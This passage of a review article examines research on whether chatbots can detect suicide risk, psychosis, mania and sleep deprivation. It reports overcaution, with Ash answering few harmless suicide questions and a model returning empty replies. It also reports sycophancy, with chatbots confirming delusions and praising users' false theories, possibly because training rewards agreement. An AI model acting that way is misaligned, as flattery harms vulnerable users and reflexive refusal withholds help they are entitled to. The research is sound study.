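The Ash audit relied on clinicians reading real conversations, which is slow and requires users' consent. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed an automated alternative called VERA-MH, in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot replies, and another language model judges the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Spring Health researchers, compared the judge with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. Both assessed whether the chatbot detected potential risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of AI.

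Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, about as high as one could reasonably hope. But the models tested as judges identified only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. A company relying on such a judge alone would miss roughly one in five of the chatbot's worst failures.

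The averages also hide some disagreements among the clinicians. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

In half of the conversations, the judge found that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and rated this failure as potentially harmful. The chatbots included GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old, so the share may have changed. The result still matters because detecting suicidal thoughts depends heavily on information that people don't volunteer.

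The simulated users are a weak point. The researchers assigned each one a level of suicide risk, and the clinicians' ratings matched it 72% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians saw less risk than the researchers had intended. The models may have played their parts too mildly, or the clinicians may have underestimated the danger, and there is no real person whose state could settle the question. The clinicians' ratings of how openly users disclosed their thoughts matched the instructions only 37% of the time, so it is unclear how well VERA-MH tests chatbots on guarded users, whose suicidal thoughts are the hardest to detect.

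Anthropic's scores from December 2025 also grade how models reply, rather than whether they detect risk, and only the test of longer conversations clearly separated its models. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 97.2% on single messages with clear risk, nearly as high as Opus 4.5, but 56% in longer conversations, 30 points below Opus 4.5. The criteria for longer conversations include whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. A model could therefore recognise the danger and still fail because it offered hotline numbers too insistently.

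Opus 4.5 also refused only 0.075% of benign requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Anthropic took these low rates as a sign that Claude gauges users' intent well, but they are better evidence that it can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. A suicidal person can ask a harmless question, and this kind of test would not show whether Claude had noticed anything wrong.

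Later results do not show a clear trend. On Anthropic's multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 94%. Anthropic had updated its graders to check for crisis referral, so these figures may not be comparable with those from 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 replied to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The 2025 tests omitted the system prompt to measure the model's underlying tendencies, so similar tests would not measure the effect of the June change. Other companies' apps would not automatically benefit from that change.

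*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) came closer to measuring recognition separately from response. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. Each conversation had its own checklist, with some items about recognising the crisis and others about the response, such as resources and de-escalation. The median model satisfied 82.5% of the recognition items, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20.2%, so its replies often showed no sign that it had recognised a crisis.

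Models missed at least one resource step in 35.3% of the conversations in which they satisfied every recognition item. In a sample of 200 conversations with these omissions, 94.5% still offered the user some route to human help, and the usual fault was guidance that was incomplete or too generic.

Even the recognition scores depend on what the model wrote. The clinicians agreed least on these items, because nobody had settled whether a reply must name the distress or may show understanding in other ways. A tactful reply that doesn't name the distress could lose marks under the stricter reading. To measure detection directly, researchers have to ask the model for a judgment, as Kalinich and colleagues did, or use a classifier whose flags they can check.

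Tests that reward refusal can overstate how well a model detects suicidal thoughts, because they can count an empty or cautious reply as a success. In DistressBench, one model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Its filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger.

Ash may benefit from a similar effect. On published test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, it gave harmful replies less often overall than any of the six general-purpose models compared. But it directly answered only 27% of low-risk questions about suicide, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, while the GPT-5 models answered about 90%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect indiscriminate avoidance rather than an ability to identify who is at risk.

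### Recognising is not predicting

Suicide was hard to predict long before chatbots existed. In *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from the previous fifty years. They found that known risk factors, including earlier suicidal thoughts, predicted later attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. Because most of the studies had examined risk factors one at a time, the researchers recommended shifting to machine learning, which can combine many weak signals.

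The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed eight years later had not solved the problem. More computing power may help, but it can't supply facts missing from a person's records, such as a quarrel that has not happened yet.

The two reviews mostly concern long periods. The average study in the 2017 review lasted nearly ten years, whereas a chatbot operator wants to know whether a user is at risk tonight. A conversation could contain short-term information that medical records lack, including what the person intends to do in the next hour. Chat transcripts might therefore predict imminent attempts better than older data did. To test this, researchers would have to link transcripts to what happened to people afterwards. Kalinich and colleagues scored models against labelled statements, Stamatis and colleagues checked whether people received crisis resources, and Bentley and colleagues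 graded simulated conversations, so their results can't show whether transcripts predict attempts.

Clinicians disagree about whether to sort people by risk. Saltz and Leibowicz report the worry that someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, while someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may suffer harm in the mental health system. A chatbot can do much that is useful without such a label. If a user writes that they want to die, it makes sense to take them seriously, ask about their safety and offer a helpline, even though most people who say this will not attempt suicide. But the case for sending police to the user's home rests largely on a prediction that the person would otherwise come to serious harm.

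## Detecting psychosis

A chatbot can ask a user directly about suicidal thoughts. Direct questions work less well for delusions, because people believe their delusions and would rarely describe them as delusions. A system therefore has to rely on how people write and what they claim to be true.

### The form of speech and the content of belief

Psychosis can disrupt the form of speech, so that one phrase no longer follows from the last. A program can measure this by turning each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing neighbouring phrases, usually by cosine similarity:

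similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for two successive phrases. To get a · b, the program multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds the results. To get |a|, it squares the numbers in a, adds the squares and takes the square root. Phrases that are close in meaning score near 1.

Suppose someone writes, "I fed the cat this morning. She likes the fish one best. Parliament runs on copper." A program might represent each sentence with two numbers, one for household matters and one for public affairs. With the invented values (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9), the similarity is 0.97 between the first two sentences and 0.45 between the second and third. The program would treat that drop as a loss of coherence. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per phrase, but the calculation is the same.

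*Automated Analysis of Free Speech Predicts Psychosis Onset in High-Risk Youths* (Bedi et al., 2015) measured how closely consecutive phrases were related in meaning in interviews with 34 young people at high risk, five of whom later developed psychosis. Combined with two measures of grammar, this measure identified the five without error. But five cases are very few, and the study tested whether spoken interviews could predict later psychosis, not whether typed chat could reveal present psychosis. Chatbot users also jump between subjects for ordinary reasons, such as having several unrelated questions.

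Suppose someone writes, "The thoughts about quitting my job aren't mine. My neighbour puts them in my head at night, and only I can expose him." These sentences follow from one another, so a coherence measure would detect little wrong. The evidence of psychosis is in the content, which combines thought insertion (the belief that someone else is placing thoughts in one's mind) with persecution and a special mission. This content is evidence only if the writer means it, since the same lines could be fiction.

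Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, note that recognising delusions depends more on context and background knowledge than measuring coherence does. They had three language models read transcripts of 122 audio diaries by people with at least moderate persecutory thinking. The models' majority vote on whether a diary contained delusional content had an F1 score of 0.87. The two clinical psychologists who labelled the diaries initially agreed on only 61.8% of them, and an adjudicator settled the rest.

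With minimal instructions, the models assigned too many types of delusion, and only 52% to 60% of these were correct. Definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised this to between 67% and 75%. Having the models debate their disagreements worked less well than a simple vote, because they reached consensus too early. All the diarists already had persecutory thoughts, so these scores are a poor guide to how often the models would raise false alarms about ordinary people.

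### Reading psychiatric interviews

Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested whether models could identify people at clinical high risk of psychosis, who have milder psychotic symptoms and some loss of functioning. The study, led from Oxford and King's College London, excluded anyone who had ever had a psychotic disorder, so it tested whether models could recognize a risk state, not psychosis itself. It also didn't test whether they could predict who would later become psychotic.

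The researchers gave 11 models transcripts of the first half hour of interviews with 373 people, some of whom had several interviews. The interview covers 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and hearing voices. For each one, a model rated severity and frequency from 0 to 6, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into a yes or no for high risk. Trained researchers' ratings supplied the reference labels. Four of the models show the range of results:

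| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 93% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 79% | 93% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 62% | 55% | 74% |

Llama 3.2 3B flagged nearly everyone as high-risk and was still right 65% of the time, because about 63% of the assessments met the high-risk criteria. Llama 3.3 70B was much more accurate, but it flagged 42% of the assessments that did not meet the criteria.

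Two experts examined the 15 cases in which the model's ratings were furthest from the researchers'. In eight, the model had treated normal or culturally accepted experiences as symptoms. For example, a participant who worried about being bullied could receive a high score for suspiciousness. In two other cases, the experts thought the model's score was correct given the transcript. In 2.7% of the summaries the experts checked, the model made an unsupported statement that affected the score, usually that a symptom had distressed the person or disrupted their life.

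Specificity may be lower than 58% among chatbot users, because the comparison group were healthy volunteers who took no psychiatric medication. Many chatbot users have anxiety, trauma or depression, which can look more like early psychosis. But the team used only models it could run on its own computers, to protect privacy, and stronger commercial models might do better. According to the University of Oxford, clinicians would still see every patient and make the decisions in the service the researchers plan, whereas a chatbot that acts on its own inference has no clinician checking it.

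### Why ordinary chat is harder

An interviewer assessing psychosis asks about each symptom and follows up on how often it happens and how sure the person is. If the person says they have never heard voices, that is informative, but a chatbot user who has never mentioned voices may just have been discussing something else. Models also have this advantage in other tests that use interviews, including a comparison of ten models with 108 clinicians described in idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026).

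*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) provides direct evidence of how much accuracy depends on the questions asked. The study drew on the same international research project as the Oxford and King's study. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 24 psychiatric symptoms from transcripts of either structured interviews about psychotic symptoms or open-ended interviews. The researchers compared its total scores with clinical ratings using an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. For English transcripts, the correlation was 0.73 with structured interviews, about the level an older study had found between human raters, but only 0.42 with open-ended ones.

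The model's total scores from the open interviews were about ten points too low on average. Suspiciousness and hallucinations were among the symptoms it underrated most, probably because the interviewers hadn't asked about them. Underrating is likely to be worse in ordinary chat, since even an open-ended interviewer is trying to learn about the person. The tendency to overestimate illness in structured interviews may therefore not carry over to chatbots, where missing people who don't mention their symptoms could be the bigger problem.

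### Chat logs from people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In a delusional spiral, the user's beliefs grow more extreme over a long exchange, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

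The researchers read the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, each with a description and examples. They had Gemini 3 Flash read every message, together with the three before it, and rate how well each code fitted it from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The code for delusional thinking required the user to show genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible "relative to shared reality". It excluded jokes, fiction and common beliefs such as astrology and the major religions. Gemini assigned this code to 15.5% of users' messages.

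To check the coding, three team members labelled each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Across all the codes, their agreement with each other was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and Gemini's agreement with their majority view was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa. But half of the messages were chosen from those Gemini had already marked as matches. In the other half, chosen at random, the human majority upheld only 19 of Gemini's 49 matches. That result pools all 28 codes, so it doesn't give the error rate for delusional thinking, but it is a reason to treat the 15.5% as rough.

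Explicit statements were easier to code. When two researchers reviewed every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal, they confirmed 69 of 81.

Moore and colleagues warn against using the codes to distinguish delusional logs from others. They excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show how often the codes would match messages from someone who is well. They recommend the tool for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

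*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a similar definition and found similar limits. Three people judged whether users' messages endorsed a delusion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. A language model flagged 80% of the messages that at least two of them judged delusional, and 67% of the messages it flagged met that standard.

### Following language over time

Labels on single messages can miss a gradual change. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each of a chatbot's replies may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows that someone is becoming psychotic.

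In *AI Psychosis* (March 2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues tried to measure how delusion-related language changes over a conversation. They gave a language model five posts by a Reddit user and had it imitate that person through 34 turns with a chatbot. Some of the imitated users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The others came from forums on subjects like cooking and physics. A classifier scored every turn for delusion-related language. The scores rose over the conversation for the first group and stayed level or fell for the second.

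The classifier had an F1 of 0.91 on unseen posts, but its labels came from the forums. When two people read 100 of the posts, their joint judgments matched the forum labels 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Some of the forums were for depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself, or for excessive daydreaming, and people with these experiences usually know what is real. A rising score could therefore mean that the simulated user was talking more about unreality, not that a belief was becoming a delusion. Because a language model wrote the users' side, the study is better evidence about how a conversation between two chatbots drifts than about what happens to people.

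### Poor replies and missed symptoms

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send and matched each with a message of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

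The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the controls with the free version of ChatGPT, and about nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the figures describe earlier versions of ChatGPT.

The ratings don't show why the replies were poor. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a reply in which ChatGPT offered to help the user "spot the clues" that a man was "really not himself". The model may have missed the sign of delusion, taken the message as a game, or recognized the delusion and gone along with it because its training rewards agreement. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists recognition, avoiding reinforcement, acknowledging urgency and offering resources as separate parts of a good reply. The researchers hope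 to assess each part separately in later work.

The same uncertainty affects the study's exploratory finding that grandiose and disorganised messages drew worse replies than delusional ones. Grandiosity may be harder to recognise because it resembles ambition, or a chatbot trained to be encouraging may be especially likely to encourage it.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish between some of these explanations. The study simulated conversations between six models and 30 invented users, each in two versions with the same level of distress, one with a delusion and one without. The models detected distress about equally often in both versions. But when the distress was part of a delusion, some models more often failed to act on it, and were less likely to direct the user to help by a factor of up to 4.5.

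Recognising the delusion was a separate difficulty, so poor replies can have different causes in different models. Replies improved when the researchers had a model first assess whether the user was delusional and then gave it guidance on how to respond, but the models that most needed this help were unreliable at making the assessment. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 hardly needed the help, since fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users confirmed the delusion at all.

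### Religion, fiction, persecution and science

Many sincere religious claims would sound extremely implausible if a stranger made them for the first time. The Stanford codes exclude common beliefs, which protects members of large religions better than members of small ones. The codes could mark a member of a tiny new movement as delusional for a belief that the whole congregation shares. The exclusion can also hide illness, because someone who is convinced that God has ordered them to stop eating might say so in entirely orthodox language. A clinician would want to know whether the belief is new for the person and whether their community shares it, but a transcript may not show either.

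Fiction can be hard to distinguish from sincere belief, even though users who want a story usually ask for one. One person in the Stanford study began by generating fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another wrote stories about cosmology, built a form of mysticism out of them and eventually identified the chatbot with one of its beings. At some point these users began to mean what they wrote, and a system that reads only four messages at a time could easily miss the change. The researchers repeatedly revised Gemini's instructions to help it tell role play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes.

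Whether a belief about being persecuted is delusional depends on facts outside the conversation. "My ex always knows where I am" could come from someone with a delusion or someone with a tracker hidden in their car. A model can judge how plausible the claim sounds, but it can't check for a tracker. Some real victims will describe elaborate surveillance, and some delusions are about ordinary things, like a partner's affair. A person can also have a stalker and be psychotic. A system that treats the fear itself as the symptom will repeat the mistake that the interview study found with bullying.

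In the Stanford logs, nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. Plenty of healthy amateurs believe they have overturned relativity, so being wrong about physics is not in itself psychosis. It matters more whether the person keeps the belief despite good evidence against it, since the standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence. A chatbot can partly test this by raising a serious objection and seeing how the user responds.

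That test works only if the chatbot objects to the user's false claims. One user in the study came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after a chatbot gave them an incorrect explanation of physics. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics while a chatbot compared them to geniuses. These users may have thought a knowledgeable source had checked and approved their work. Their confidence is weaker evidence of illness than the same confidence in someone who had heard the objections and dismissed them.

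### Race, dialect and second languages

Differences in how people speak are most likely to distort measures of form. A program that learned word meanings mainly from standard written English may represent dialect words poorly and score a coherent speaker as incoherent. People writing in a second language may use short, loosely connected sentences because they lack the vocabulary for longer ones. Hitczenko and colleagues (2022) warned in *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology* that automated language analysis could carry racial bias into psychiatric assessment.

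The newer evidence is fairly reassuring, though limited. In the study by Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, the best model's false positive rates for other ethnic groups were within about two percentage points of its rate for White participants, and its sensitivity differed by one to eight points. The largest sensitivity gap, for American Indian and Alaska Native participants, had a confidence interval from 15 points in one direction to 25 in the other, so the results don't rule out a serious disparity. The false positive rate was slightly lower for people whose first language was not English than for native speakers. The model flagged symptoms in non-binary participants 18 points more often than in men, though part of that gap may reflect real differences in symptoms.

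All of these comparisons depend on the researchers' ratings being correct. If the raters were too quick to see paranoia in a Black participant's distrust of the police, a model that made the same mistake would look both accurate and fair. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Detecting it would require checking the ratings, for instance by having clinicians rate the same transcripts with and without information about the speaker's race.

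Chen, Horga and Escola found that o3-mini did about as well on structured interviews in other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean, as on those in English, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70. This suggests that a model can assess people in other languages, but it is weak evidence about people who write to a chatbot in a language they know imperfectly. In the structured English interviews, the model overrated disorganised thinking, the symptom that seems easiest to confuse with unfamiliar grammar. Both studies used careful transcripts of speech, so neither tested how models handle the slang, misspellings and missing punctuation of typed chat.

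## Detecting mania and sleep deprivation

Mania and sleep deprivation are easy to confuse in text because each can lead to the other. People in a manic episode need less sleep, so they get less. In people with bipolar disorder, lost sleep can also trigger an episode.

### Two ways to sleep three hours

Someone who writes "I slept three hours and can't think" needed more sleep than they got, which is ordinary sleep deprivation. Someone who writes "I slept three hours and feel wonderful" doesn't seem to have missed the sleep, which fits mania better. A system that extracted only the number of hours would treat the two messages alike.

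Feeling wonderful after a short night is weak evidence of mania. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024), 22 healthy women slept at most three hours on each of two nights and reported how sleepy they felt. They felt sleepier on average, but some noticed little difference and some felt less sleepy than before. Feeling terrible doesn't rule out mania either, because people in a mixed episode have manic and depressive symptoms at once. They may sleep little, race through ideas and be miserable.

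Knowing what a person does when they have a chance to sleep helps distinguish mania from sleep deprivation. A student whose exam is over will usually go to bed. Someone with insomnia lies awake wishing they could sleep, whereas someone who is manic may see no reason to try. A chatbot could ask about this, but the answer can change within days. A person with bipolar disorder who works through three nights might complain of exhaustion on Monday and feel superb by Thursday. A chatbot that correctly inferred sleep deprivation on Monday would then need to revise that explanation.

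### Signs of mania in writing

Clinicians recognise mania partly by how a person sounds. *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which describes manic speech as "rapid, pressured, loud and difficult to interrupt". Text doesn't convey loudness and conveys little of the speed, so a text-based system has to rely mainly on what users write and how much. According to *Acoustic and Natural Language Markers for Bipolar Disorder*, content can reveal grandiosity and changes in a person's activities, and people often say more than usual during manic episodes. In a chat, a manic user might claim to have made a discovery that will make them famous, ask for help with a novel, a restaurant and a patent within an hour, and send 200 messages overnight.

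These signs of mania can all have innocent explanations. A programmer can send a chatbot 200 messages in a day, and many people take on more projects than they will finish. Jumps between subjects are stronger evidence of mania when they occur within one train of thought than between separate requests.

Most research on manic language is about speech. Zaher and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found that manic patients strayed from the point, repeated words and made more grammatical errors. They excluded written text because writers have probably edited it. Chat messages fall in between, because people type them but often send them without rereading. The review also found no study that compared bipolar disorder with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), borderline personality disorder or mood changes caused by drugs. This gap is serious because people with ADHD can also be talkative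 and distractible, so a sign that separates manic people from healthy ones may not separate them from people with ADHD.

Word choice and grammar may reveal little about current mood. For *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues (2026) recorded 61 Japanese patients with bipolar disorder and 99 people with no psychiatric history as they chatted with a clinician, described pictures and retold a folk tale. A classifier that used only their wording distinguished patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, while one that used only the sound of their voices reached 0.91.

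With voice and wording combined, the classifier could still separate healthy people from patients who were currently well (AUC 0.87). But it could not reliably tell patients with manic or mixed symptoms from patients who were well (AUC 0.60, which could be due to chance). It seems to have detected the illness, or perhaps the medication all the patients took, more than their mood.

The comparison between manic and well patients involved only 36 people, and most symptoms were mild to moderate. The wording measures covered features such as emotional vocabulary and sentence structure. These measures would largely miss the meaning of "I'm founding four companies tonight", which a modern language model would capture.

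### Ten models and 108 clinicians

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether language models can recognise manic symptoms. In the study, led from Mannheim in Germany, a trained actor improvised three psychiatric interviews of about half an hour each, playing a patient with depression in one, mania in another and schizophrenia in the third. Ten models read the transcripts. The 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the videos, and the majority rated only one.

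Models and clinicians rated the same 100 features from the AMDP system, a symptom list widely used in German-speaking psychiatry. They marked each as absent, present or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings. GPT-5.1, the model the researchers chose for the main comparison, gave these results:

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' average | Clinicians' range |
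|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% | 36–89% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% | 37–83% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% | 36–79% |

GPT-5.1 had its largest lead in the manic interview, where it beat about 93% of the clinicians. That lead was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. They warn that picking the best of ten models, and the best settings for it, inflates the result. Given the same symptom definitions, the weakest models agreed with the experts on only 53% of the manic interview's features.

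GPT-5.1 made 24 mistakes on the manic interview, but in only three did it miss a symptom that the experts had found. In five others, it marked a symptom as present when the experts had not. In the remaining 16, it confused absent symptoms with symptoms that nobody could judge from the interview. Nine features, such as restlessness, depend on seeing the person. Excluding them raised the model's accuracy on the manic interview to 81%.

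A good model can list the symptoms in a transcript of florid mania about as well as a junior clinician who watches the video. However, the researchers did not ask the models whether the patient was manic, and they had only one manic performance, in which a psychiatrist drew out the symptoms from an actor briefed to show a typical case. Mild hypomania would be much harder to detect in someone who thinks they are having a good week and wants help with a spreadsheet.

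### Comparing people with themselves

Mania is a change from how a person usually is, so a system needs to know what is usual for them. One simple measure of change is a z-score:

z = (today's value − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the person normally varies from day to day. Suppose Ana usually sends 20 messages a day with a standard deviation of 8, and Ben sends 70 with a standard deviation of 25. If each sends 60 on Tuesday, Ana's z-score is 5, far above her average, and Ben's is −0.4, slightly below his. A fixed threshold of 50 messages would flag both of them.

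New users have no baseline to compare against. Someone who starts using the chatbot during a manic episode will have an elevated baseline, and may look depressed when they recover. If the system keeps updating the average, it can miss a slow rise over several weeks because the average rises too. A high score shows only that something has changed, and the cause could be a new job.

Researchers have to follow the same people through different moods to find out whether such changes reveal mania. Only 14 of the 43 studies that Zaher and colleagues reviewed did so, for periods from two days to 16 months, and none predicted a coming change of mood. One of them analysed phone calls by 51 patients. Men spoke louder and faster as their mania grew more severe, whereas women spoke more quietly and less clearly. Groups can change in opposite directions, which is another reason to compare people with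 themselves at other times.

Phone use has been no more reliable. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a systematic review, describes a year-long series of studies that looked for changes in the one or two weeks before an episode. Five measures changed before depression, including outgoing calls and the time the screen was on. Only two, both counts of unanswered calls, helped to identify a coming manic episode. A separate analysis found that no measure of social contact significantly distinguished manic episodes from periods when patients were well.

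*Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) tracked the posts of users who had disclosed bipolar disorder, before and after their diagnosis, and compared them with posts by users who had disclosed depression or no mood disorder. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had used social media records this way. The design is useful, but a diagnosis date is a poor marker of mania. Yamaguchi and colleagues put the average delay in diagnosing bipolar disorder at about six years, so many of these users had probably been through several episodes by the time they were diagnosed.

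The clearest example of thin data is *HARBOR* (Siddhant, 2025), which trained a language model to rate a person's mood from −3 (severe depression) to +3 (severe mania). The model matched people's own ratings 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of the simpler statistical models and 29% for the best general-purpose language model, Gemini 3 Pro. But the dataset came from only three patients, with 48 monthly records each. The test used 48 of the 144 records, so 69% amounts to 33 correct answers.

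HARBOR's training data for the main test included other months from the same three people. When Siddhant split the records by patient, accuracy fell to 56%. The inputs were figures such as sleep, steps, blood tests, spending and questionnaire scores for depression and anxiety, not conversation. Monthly records could easily miss a manic episode that lasted ten days. Gemini scored low mostly because it chose the wrong exact number. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the patients' own, so it put the months in roughly the right order.

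### What users say about sleep, and when they write

The best evidence of sleep loss in a chat is usually the user's own statement, although people may exaggerate or miscount. Message times can also limit estimates of how long a user slept. If the longest gap between messages over 24 hours is three hours and forty minutes, the user can't have slept longer than that at a stretch, though they could have slept more in total. A long gap establishes much less, because the user might have been asleep, at work or lying awake. Message times can therefore help identify some people who are barely sleeping, but not those with insomnia who leave their phones alone.

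The longest gap between messages is a better measure of sleep than the number of messages sent at 4 a.m., since it doesn't depend on when the person normally sleeps. It fails if two people share an account or if software sends messages automatically.

A language model can see when a message was sent only if the app includes that information. Some users have complained that recent Claude models tell them to go to bed. The advice may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the model has detected sleep loss. The model could be reacting to a long conversation or a mention of the hour, or repeating a habit acquired in training. The complaints also come mostly from people who found the advice unwelcome, so they don't show how often it was right.

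### Language after a night without sleep

Losing a night's sleep may have little effect on some verbal tasks. In *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, Holding, Sundelin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 183 healthy adults to a night without sleep or a normal night in bed. The next day, participants had one minute per letter to name words beginning with F, A and S. The sleepless group averaged 41 words and the rested group 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also did equally well at describing words for a partner to guess, and they spoke for about as long.

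Sleep loss affected performance on a task in which one person told another how to build a model from nine plastic bricks. When the builder had not slept, the pair placed about one fewer brick correctly. When the person giving instructions had not slept, the pair did slightly better, which surprised the researchers.

A chatbot is thus unlikely to detect a sleepless night from how much a person writes or how easily they find words. Repeatedly misreading instructions might be a better sign. But the experiment tested speech in short tasks after a single night without sleep, and the researchers counted words and bricks but did not analyse sentences. Going longer without sleep, or doing a long and boring task, could affect language more.

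### Typing speed and errors

Researchers have studied typing rhythm more than wording. For *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (2017), Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues linked the Bing searches of 31,793 people to sleep data from their wristbands and timed 69 million keystrokes. People typed 1.2% more slowly after one night of less than six hours in bed than after two longer nights, and 4.8% more slowly after two short nights in a row. An average keystroke took 225 milliseconds, so the delays were about 3 and 11 milliseconds per keystroke.

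Other influences were larger. Typing speed varied by 18% with the time of day and by 19% with the time since waking. People who went to bed at least an hour later than usual, but spent seven to eight hours in bed, typed 7.3% more slowly the next day, a bigger drop than after two short nights. Early sleepers were slowest at about 4 a.m. and late sleepers between 6 and 7 a.m. The researchers left out nights of less than four hours, as is common in sleep studies, so their figures don't cover the nearly sleepless nights that matter most here.

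*Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small effects in 366 first-year doctors in the United States. The doctors typed fastest about seven and a half hours after waking, when they were 0.1 standard deviations above their own average. By about 15 hours, they were 0.1 below it. If typing speeds follow a bell curve, a random session at 15 hours would be slower than one at seven and a half hours in only about 56% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The length of the last sleep made no significant difference.

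More detailed timing gave better results in a very small study. In *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015) had 14 people copy Wikipedia articles when rested, and again after waking them by telephone soon after they had fallen asleep. A classifier that used how long people held down each key separated the two conditions with an AUC of 0.93, and 0.91 in a repeat of the experiment, compared with 0.73 and 0.79 for average typing speed alone. But the experiment tested grogginess on waking, which typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, and not the effects of losing sleep. The method also needs a rested sample from the same person.

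Typing errors don't clearly distinguish mania from sleep deprivation. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, a review, associates frequent use of the backspace key with mania, on the theory that manic people have trouble holding back mistakes. The evidence is slight. One of the keyboard studies described in *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder* followed 19 people for eight weeks. Fang and colleagues found that deletions barely changed with hours awake, and note that people also delete text when editing carefully.

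Chatbots that take spoken input could analyse the user's voice instead. Thoret and colleagues recorded their 22 participants reading from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after the two short nights. A classifier identified the sleep-deprived recordings with 77% accuracy when trained on other recordings of the same women. Accuracy fell to 56%, again close to chance, for women whose recordings were not in the training data.

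These sleep studies measured searches, phone typing, copied articles and speech. None tested a chatbot, so there is no error rate for a chatbot that infers sleep loss from ordinary conversation. Such a chatbot would often lack the necessary data anyway. A website or app can record keystrokes as the user types, but a model that receives only the finished message has no record of how long it took to type.

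### Night shifts, newborns and deadlines

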